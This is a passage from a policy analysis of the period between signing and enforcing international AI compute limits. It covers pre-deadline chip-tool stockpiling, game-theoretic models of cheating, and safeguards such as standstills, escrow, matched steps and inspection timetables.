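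The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled a total of 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). That would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. The two estimates cover different buyers and periods and may count different units, so they do not confirm each other. Both still suggest that the stockpile was large enough to keep factories making AI processors well after the deadline.

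Trade statistics give firmer figures for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. China could never buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it could buy immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. These can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. In June 2023, the Dutch government announced limits on the better immersion machines (Tom's Hardware, *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*). From September, exporters needed a licence, but ASML had one for shipments during 2023, so the practical deadline was 1 January 2024.

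The table shows China's imports of Dutch lithography machines around that deadline. The figures for 2023 come from the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*, and those for 2024 from TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024). The December value is inferred from the 41 per cent fall that TrendForce reports for January, which appears to be relative to the previous month.

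| Month | Machines | Value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 21 | $673 million |
| November 2023 | 16 | $763 million |
| December 2023 | Not given | About $1,130 million |
| January 2024 | 20 | $666 million |
| February 2024 | 12 | $390 million |

The value for November was more than ten times that of a year earlier. The average price per machine rose from $32 million in October to almost $48 million in November, which suggests buyers were taking more of the advanced models the rule would soon cover. In the South China Morning Post's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, described the surge as a buying spree before the controls. The government did cut the period short for a few customers. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on 1 January that the Dutch authorities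 had recently revoked part of its licence for 2023.

Buying continued after the deadline, though. January's imports were still about six times those of January 2023, and Chinese factories turned to a less capable immersion machine, the NXT:1980i, which remained available. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants tighter controls, estimates that the factories bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* warns that nobody can reconstruct those numbers from ASML's accounts. If the estimates are right, China bought about 70 per cent of the immersion machines that ASML sold in those two years. A buyer can thus grow faster than its supplier by taking a larger share of the output, and a country could add AI chips quickly in the same way.

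Some of this buying would have happened without any deadline. China has tried to build up its own chip industry since at least 2015, and the five largest equipment makers sold it $38 billion of products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. There is also no comparison group like the open waters around Kiribati. If buyers had only brought purchases forward, sales should have slumped afterwards, and to some extent they did. *Dutch exports to China tumble* (Bermingham 2025) reports that China's imports from the Netherlands fell by more than 10 per cent in March 2025 as ASML neared the end of its backlog. China's share of ASML's system sales also fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, though tighter controls could have caused part of that fall.

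The machines were still useful long after delivery. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's existing machines to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. But lithography machines need parts and maintenance, so a government can reduce their value later by restricting them. By April 2024 the United States was pressing the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold before the controls began, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

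Buyers also act before anyone has published terms. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, bought enough ASML machines for about three years of expansion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iXBT's *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026). These machines would let them keep growing if governments tightened the controls again. There is less evidence of this kind for finished AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* reports that Chinese firms acquired hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, but ordinary demand could explain those purchases.

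Export controls are unilateral rules, so the Chinese companies broke no promise and endangered no agreement by buying early. The worst they risked was a stricter rule, which they expected anyway. Their purchases are good evidence that firms can gain something useful and lasting before a deadline, but they don't show whether a government would do the same if it risked losing an agreement it wanted.

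### The European Union's extra time for older models

The EU's AI Act is also a unilateral rule, but it applies to models instead of machines. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Models put on the EU market since that date must comply from the start, but those already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Providers must, for example, document each model and publish a summary of its training data.

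This rewards early release, but it doesn't seem to have made companies hurry much. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, although releasing it a week earlier would have given the company two more years to bring that model into compliance. xAI released Grok 4 in July, before the cut-off, but companies were launching new models every few weeks that year, so the date is weak evidence that xAI hurried.

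The EU's reward for releasing a model early was probably too small to matter. The EU duties do not stop a company from training or selling a model, and the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. OpenAI had also announced that it would sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice. A treaty that banned all later models of the same size would reward finishing early far more. The EU rule also depends on when a company releases a model, so a company could not qualify by training one and keeping it private. A treaty that grandfathered every model already trained would protect private models too.

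### Whether old models keep their value

AI models normally age quickly. A model that led the field one year can look ordinary the next, and customers move to better ones. If this continued under an agreement, a company would have little reason to rush to finish a model, because the model would soon lose its value.

Models lose their value mainly because developers train better ones, which the agreement would stop. Old models would still lose value if researchers found ways to get better models from small training runs, and the agreement might not prevent that. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would leave twice that capacity unmonitored.

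However, Scher notes that many ideas work at a small scale but fail at a large one, so researchers need big experiments to find out which are worth pursuing. A developer could therefore also use the interval to test its most promising ideas on tens of thousands of chips while that was legal. After the effective date, it would know which ideas worked, and a rival that had held back could no longer legally run the same tests.

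Model weights are also far easier to keep than weapons. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary fast network connection (ten gigabits per second) could copy it in about 27 minutes. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know that it is gone, but they can't tell from watching an engineer delete a model whether other copies exist. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had used more training compute than their draft treaty would allow, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

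A hidden copy is useful only if its owner has chips to run it. Serving millions of customers would take a large data centre, where inspectors might notice it, but running one copy for a small team would take far fewer chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model compressed to one byte per weight. A party that kept a forbidden model could therefore use it for research or intelligence work, but would struggle to make much money from it.

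### Whether rivals could answer in time

Large data centres are hard to hide. A government that sees its rival expanding can complain before the agreement takes effect, expand in turn or refuse to ratify.

But it may not notice when a company moves chips from customers to training inside an existing building, and it may lack the chips to respond. If it has them, the two sprints may cancel out, as Arden's and Brey's did, but both sides will have trained the models the agreement was supposed to prevent.

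A large model finished just before the deadline leaves the other side no lawful way to match it, as do guns that arrive in the valley on the last evening before a truce. How serious the disadvantage is depends on how long the weaker side would need to catch up, which is the subject of Gan's model.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

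Suppose that the leader halts when the gap in capability is G. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If diffusion provides about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, as Gan's figures imply, T is 12 months. The follower has only six months of progress to make up, but it needs a year because most of the help from diffusion fades on the way.

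Suppose both countries pause and the follower later resumes in secret. The gap has not changed, but both sides have kept adding chips. After a year their compute has quadrupled, so the follower's own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start. It therefore needs less time to catch up.

| Months of pause before secret work begins | Months needed to catch up | Can cooperation continue? |
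|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

The last column comes from a second part of the model, in which each country decides whether to cheat and how much monitoring to pay for. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without a timely answer receives 3.2. Inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so it stays hidden for w months with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

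1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so less time to respond means more monitoring is needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a minimum w of 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up faster than this, enough monitoring to deter it would lower payoffs by more than the agreement raises them. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months of pause.

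Gan presents these parameters as illustrative. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to determine their values. The result depends heavily on these choices. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, while doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a warning, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the beginning, so the two could not cooperate at all unless monitoring became cheaper.

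Some of the assumptions also make the model's answer more pessimistic. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. It also lets compute grow freely, whereas an agreement that limited chip production would slow that growth. The model is more optimistic in assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments believe the inspectors' findings.

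### What the model implies for the interval

Gan's model covers secret violations of a pause, starting when the pause begins. It does not include the period between signing and the effective date, so applying it to that period requires inference.

A follower could double its chips in the interval before a pause without training any models. Because compute doubles every six months in the model, the follower would start the pause with the compute it would otherwise have had six months later. It could then catch up in 10.25 months instead of 12, and with everything else unchanged, cooperation would become unsustainable at about month 13 instead of month 19. Some of the harm from stockpiling before an agreement could therefore come more than a year later, when a breakout became tempting.

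Training during the interval could shorten or lengthen the follower's catch-up time, depending on which side did it. Under the constant-speed formula, a follower that halved the gap before the effective date would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, a slightly larger reduction than a year of pause causes in the full model. A leader that widened the gap by a third would raise the follower's catch-up time to almost 14 months. A sprint by the leader could therefore make a later breakout less tempting to the follower. But it would also produce a more powerful model under time pressure, and the follower might refuse to freeze its position that far behind.

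Gan's inspectors deter cheating because a government that discovers a secret programme will resume its own. The inference is limited because this threat does not work before the effective date, when neither side has paused its programme or has to hide it. Better monitoring alone would not deter a sprint in that interval.

### Whether the gain would be worth the damage

Governments would have to want an AI agreement very badly to conclude one at all, which is the main reason to doubt that they would endanger it for a few months of progress. Gan's payoffs can illustrate the choice, although they describe a pause already in force. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and a successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than cooperation. A sprint during the interval that gained a fifth of the breakout advantage, or 0.14, with no other drawback, would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of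 collapse by less than about nine percentage points. For a sprint that gained the whole advantage, the threshold would rise to about 47 points, but one last training run is unlikely to achieve that much.

The answer also depends on why a government signed. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for governments that fear superintelligence whoever builds it. Such a government would see a last large training run as part of the danger, so it would gain little from the run even if the agreement survived. A government that signed mainly because it feared losing the race would value the same run much more.

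A company may see even less reason to hold back. It would own the last large model that anyone could lawfully train, while other people would bear most of the loss if the agreement failed. In that respect it resembles the directors of the Dutch companies in 1641. To protect an AI agreement, a government would have to restrain its own laboratories during the interval, before the agreement required it.

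Rivals will also judge a sprint partly by what the agreement led them to expect. The large American tests before the 150-kiloton limit did not destroy that treaty, because its timetable allowed them. But Portugal never accepted the loss of Luanda, even though the terms of 1641 had allowed the Dutch to take it. One more large model might do little damage if an AI agreement openly let each side finish the training runs it had begun. Without such a provision, starting a run the week after signing could persuade the other side that the promise was worthless.

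## Safeguards for the interval

Governments can make a rush less worthwhile by changing the terms of an agreement. In the inequality for Arden's convoys, gL(1 − r) > cL + qV, a safeguard can shorten the interval L, raise the share r that a party later gives up, or increase the right-hand side. The parties can also divide the agreement into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats.

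### Shortening the interval

A standstill can begin on the day the governments announce their agreement. For a compute cap, each government would order its developers not to start any training run above the cap and to stop any that had already passed it. The full treaty, with its registers and inspectors, could follow months later.

A standstill announced in advance can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year once test-ban talks opened, and proposed opening them on 31 October. The United States then conducted 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, although it would have held some of them anyway. The resulting moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United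 States resumed underground tests two weeks later but was not ready to start a new atmospheric series until April 1962. A compute standstill could end the same way, because developers can prepare the data and software for a large training run without starting it.

A surprise standstill also needs legal authority that already exists. On a Sunday evening in August 1971, President Nixon announced a 90-day freeze on American prices and wages that applied almost at once. He could do this because Congress had given him the power a year earlier. A government without similar power over training runs would have to ask its legislature, which would end the surprise. Legislators might resent being shown a finished agreement, and companies could challenge the order in court. A standby law would solve part of the problem, since developers would know what might be coming but not when.

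Provisional application is slower but covers more of the treaty. A useful precedent is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. Several new states had not ratified it by July 1992, so the parties began to apply it provisionally, and inspections started almost four months before it fully entered into force. Legislators are again the most likely to object, because inspectors could be inside their country's data centres before the legislators had voted on the treaty. The arrangement fails if a party ends it after learning what it wanted to know about the other side.

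Neither measure closes the verification gap unless inspectors are ready. The United States set up its inspection agency for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in January 1988, more than four months before the treaty entered into force, and rehearsed with mock inspections, so its teams could start work in July. For an AI agreement, Scher and colleagues would have governments beforehand track every cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, train staff and prepare buildings for relocated chips. Companies could install tamper-proof cameras early, so inspectors would only have to check them.

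Governments can do much of this preparation without agreeing on a cap. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Intelligence agencies may resist sharing what they know about the other side's data centres. Developers who see the preparation will also learn that a limit may be coming, so it works best if governments have already decided that late gains won't count.

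### Reducing what a party can keep

A baseline date before the negotiations became public can remove the reward for a rush that has already happened. The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this by freezing the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at 1986 levels. A country could add an unfinished factory's output to its 1986 level only if construction had begun or been contracted before 16 September 1987, when the parties adopted the text, and national legislation had provided for the factory before 1 January 1987.

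An AI agreement could treat unfinished training runs in the same way, accepting only those described in a contract or internal plan before the baseline date. Inspectors would then have to trust old records. Digital fingerprints would help from the day of signature onwards. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A developer that lodges the fingerprint of its model's weights on day 0 can later prove that the model existed by then, without revealing anything useful about it. A developer could not do this for a model trained during the verification gap. But a fingerprint lodged on day 0 cannot show whether the model existed on a baseline date sixty days earlier.

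Any baseline date set in the past favours some parties over others. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most countries' greenhouse gas targets relative to their 1990 emissions, which left Russia with a large surplus of allowances because its economy had shrunk since then. A country that was behind on the baseline date would object to an AI agreement that froze its position as of that date, and a company that finished a model a week later would object even more. The parties would also argue about what "finished" means, as negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference did over the battleship *Mutsu*.

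The agreement must then specify what happens to models created after the baseline date. Deletion is the simplest rule, but inspectors cannot prove that no other copy exists. Deletion would still reduce a model's commercial value, since a company could hardly sell access to a model it claimed to have deleted. *The Closing Window* argues that avoiding the training of dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards, which is a reason to treat deletion as a fallback if a standstill fails.

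Escrow would give the developer more reason to cooperate, because the developer would get its model back if the agreement collapsed. It would encrypt the weights and place them in a guarded store, and the decryption key would be divided so that neither government could open the file alone. Nepal used a physical version of this after its civil war. Under a 2006 agreement, Maoist fighters locked their weapons in containers and kept the keys, while United Nations monitors watched the containers. The army stored an equal number of its own weapons.

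Inspectors could run the model before placing it in escrow, to check that the file was what the developer claimed. They could not rule out other copies, so escrow has the same main weakness as deletion. Developers would also worry about theft, because one store would hold several of the most valuable models in the world. Escrow is useless for a model whose weights are already public.

A third option is to let the developer keep the model but subtract the compute used to train it from the country's later allowance. The European Union treats overfishing similarly, deducting the excess from a country's next quota and multiplying the deduction when the excess is large. Suppose Arden may use 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year for training and uses 3 × 10^26 on a hurried run after the baseline date. A double deduction would use up its allowance for 18 months. Inspectors could estimate the size of the run from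 chip and electricity records without finding every copy of the model. However, the penalty has no effect if Arden leaves the agreement before serving it. It also requires a total allowance for each country, which a cap on individual runs does not provide.

A baseline can cover chips as well. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors monitored the storage of surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An AI agreement could put chips delivered after the baseline date in storage under seal. Chips are easier to take back than weights because nobody can copy them. Storing them would also prevent a stockpile from shortening the response window later. Chipmakers and cloud companies would object to leaving billions of dollars' worth of equipment idle, and none of these rules could recover what engineers learned from a late run.

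### Raising the cost of a rush

Interim rules can also make a rush more visible and more expensive. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gave the planned date and the launch and impact areas, but not the missile's design. An interim declaration for AI could likewise give only the location, starting date and expected FLOP of each large training run.

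Scher and colleagues propose a six-stage path. Before any cap, the American and Chinese governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. Later, under the draft agreement, a state would have to submit the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

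Even a short declaration can reveal secrets. The size of a training run suggests how ambitious the developer is, and the location of a data centre could help a saboteur. Declarations can also speed up a race if one side learns that the other is further ahead than it thought. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends technologies that check declarations without exposing models, data or code, though many of these do not yet exist in tested form. The report separates two tasks for an interim regime, checking that declared computing was used as the owner claims and checking that no large undeclared computing exists. Declarations help mainly with the first.

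Interim inspections would make false declarations riskier. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty provides a precedent from late in its own interval. In August and September 1988, more than two years before the treaty entered into force, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each. Arden and Brey could begin with a few declared data centres and agree in advance what inspectors may see. Companies would object to having foreign officials near their trade secrets, and armed forces to inspections of sites they use. Governments might also hesitate to use their inspection rights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but according to Scher no member has ever done so.

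The threat of losing a benefit gives a party a reason to comply even if the agreement as a whole would survive a violation. An interim nuclear deal with Iran, which took effect in January 2014, released $4.2 billion of frozen money in eight instalments. Two of these depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted part of its enriched uranium. In the earlier example, Arden gained 36 by building up for 120 days. Suppose that Brey would notice the build-up four times out of five and would then suspend trade worth 60 to Arden. Arden's expected loss of 48 would exceed its gain, even if everything else stayed the same.

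For an AI agreement, the benefit could be licences to buy advanced chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which new chips would stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission. That would give each government power over the others' hospitals and banks as well as their laboratories. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action. A country that makes its own chips would lose less from a suspension. If both sides value the benefit highly, suspending it over a false alarm could destroy the agreement.

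### Limiting exposure with matched steps

With matched steps, each government completes its part of a step, and the next step begins only after inspectors confirm both parts. The 2015 agreement with Iran used this method for its largest exchange. Negotiators finished the text in July, but most of the nuclear sanctions stayed in place until January 2016, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had completed its first set of cuts. Matching did not protect either side from a later change of policy. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

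Supporters of an AI pause often make it conditional on others pausing too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes one proposed pause in which laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the plan has the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race but pause only in 2035. That would leave six years to test inspections before the pause, which is the hardest step, but developers would know throughout that it was coming.

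The pace of the steps is hard to set. Fixed dates oblige a party to move even if nobody has verified the previous step, whereas conditions let a party stall. Minsk II shows how conditions can fail. Ukraine was to regain control of its border only after local elections in the separatist areas, but it did not believe fair elections were possible there while Russia controlled the border. Neither step happened. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds a similar trade-off in deciding when to relax an AI limit. A fixed period is easier to verify than a condition, but a condition can track the risk more closely. The paper also warns that some parties might work to keep a limit after the danger has passed.

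Whether a party benefits from stalling depends on the rules that apply in the meantime. If a standstill continues during a dispute, the leading side keeps its lead and may be happy to wait. If the standstill lapses, the side with more spare chips gains. Negotiators could give each condition a deadline, let an independent body decide whether a party has met it, and allow the compliant side to undo its last step if the other misses the deadline. That last safeguard works for reversible steps, such as disconnecting a data centre, but not for disclosing a secret.

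Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project's plan has already drawn criticism from people who want AI to advance faster and reject its account of the danger. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, objects on strategic grounds, arguing that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing everyone else while speeding up itself. It also argues that the arms-control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, which is a general-purpose capability. This second argument is weaker against these proposals because they mostly count chips and factories, which NIPP itself lists among the inputs that matter. But giving up the same number of chips need not reduce both sides' capabilities equally, since the side with better methods would lose less.

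Later steps may also need faster checks than early ones, because growing compute shortens the response window. Matched safety research can partly offset this. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, such research keeps cooperation possible until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if both sides verifiably carry it out.

The terms of withdrawal also limit exposure when a state leaves the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to surrender or disable its chip clusters during its 12 months' notice, although a state determined to leave might refuse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A shorter period would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, but it would also give them less warning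 of a departure.

### Which checks could be ready in time

Governments could begin some checks within days because these checks rely on people and on things that are already visible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Financial rewards can help, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which Scher suggests as a model, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

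| Time needed | Checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Declarations and inspectors at the largest sites, satellites, interviews, whistleblower channels | Inspectors can see that chips are running more easily than what they are computing |
| Months | Registers of smaller clusters, auditors inside laboratories, basic controls on existing chips | Smaller sites leave fewer traces, and basic controls may not stop a determined state |
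| Years | Secure monitoring built into chips or attached to them | Engineers still have to develop, test and install it |

Sales records can help build the registers. Using figures from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced about 78 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. The researchers had matched just 15 per cent to the buildings that housed them, although they had looked only for large facilities. Governments with legal powers could do better, and most existing chips would enter the system through their owners' declarations. But undeclared chips are harder to find in smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the control of declared ones.

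Scher and colleagues would have authorities start with the most dangerous clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They estimate that a cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster of 100 would need 117 days, so inspectors would reach these clusters just before a prohibited run could finish. The very largest clusters could exceed the cap within hours, before inspectors could arrive. The same plan allows two years to find every cluster of 16 to 100, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's 120-day deadline for registering them all.

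Secure monitoring of what chips do will take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments had already tracked them. The external devices that Baker and colleagues describe, such as sensors that measure a data centre's power use, might suit existing chips better but also need more research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that some of its hardware controls are not ready to deploy.

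Until then, the draft's crude fallback is that owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what they are computing. But a shutdown would interrupt services that customers depend on, so governments would face strong pressure to grant exceptions.

Research restrictions are harder to verify. Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready for use. Governments could arrange interviews and place auditors in laboratories fairly soon, much as the United States has kept full-time government inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting work, and AI systems could review the laboratories' code, though inspectors would have to trust those systems. None of these measures would reliably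 reveal small experiments. Scher guesses that legal penalties alone would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Automation could make research harder to restrict, because AI systems that do research are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

Waiting for better tools is also risky. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or ways to train a model across many separate sites, could make verification much harder.

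### A timetable for an invented compute cap

Arden and Brey's earlier treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, starting 180 days after signature. Suppose that each country has 300,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, enough to perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. Without safeguards, each country could perform more than eighteen times the computation allowed for a single run between signature and entry into force.

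Now suppose they prepare. Secret talks begin on day −60 and become public on day −30. In each country, 240,000 of the chips are in large data centres, 45,000 in medium-sized ones and 15,000 in small clusters.

| Days | What the governments do | Main safeguard | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to −31 | Negotiate in secret, train inspectors and draft orders for a standstill | Baseline date of day −60 | Ordinary training continues |
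| −30 to −1 | Negotiate in public | Baseline date, with escrow for later models above the cap | Up to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of hurried training, whose lessons developers keep |
| 0 to 7 | Sign, declare all chips and large runs, and send inspectors to large data centres | Standstill | Up to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP before inspectors arrive |
| 8 to 45 | Extend inspections to medium-sized data centres | Standstill and interim inspections | 60,000 unwatched chips, able to perform 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP by day 45 |
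| 46 to 180 | Seek ratification, inspect small clusters and convert chips in matched batches | Matched steps and the threat of suspended trade | 15,000 unwatched chips, able to perform 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP by day 180 |
| After 180 | Apply the cap | Full inspections | Undeclared chips and hidden copies of models |

The inspections follow the principle behind Scher and colleagues' schedule, which is to reach each group of chips before it could start and finish a run above the cap. Starting on day 0, all 300,000 chips together would need almost ten days to reach the cap, so inspectors arrive at the large data centres by day 7. The 60,000 chips outside those centres would need 49 days, and the 15,000 in small clusters would need 195. A run already under way on day 0 would have a head start, so the governments must declare such runs at signature and put the partly trained models in escrow.

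From day 60, each country also adapts 160,000 chips in its large data centres so that they can run existing models but are poorly suited to training new ones. Each converts them in four batches of 40,000, with 30 days per batch. If Arden converts a batch and Brey breaks the standstill instead, Brey can use its extra 40,000 chips to perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the batch is due, which is less than half the cap. If both had agreed to convert all 160,000 at once, Brey could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same way.

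The schedule depends on honest declarations and a fairly high cap. If Arden failed to declare a fifth of its chips and nobody found them, those chips could reach the cap on day 49. If the cap were the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, 300,000 chips would reach it in less than two and a half hours, so the large data centres would have to stay switched off until inspectors arrived.

Brey's parliament could still reject the treaty on day 180. Both countries would then get their escrowed models back, having gone six months without a run above the cap. The delay also weakens the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap on day 180 would match one trained with 1.7 times as much compute on day 0.

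The largest exposure comes before signature, when the talks are public but no standstill applies. In those 30 days each country could perform computation equal to three times the cap. Escrow would keep the resulting models out of normal use if no copies leaked, but developers would keep what they had learned. The governments could reduce this exposure by keeping the talks secret for longer or by announcing a standstill as soon as the talks became public. Secrecy would leave their legislatures less time to consider the treaty, and an early standstill would bind both sides before they knew whether they could agree on anything else.
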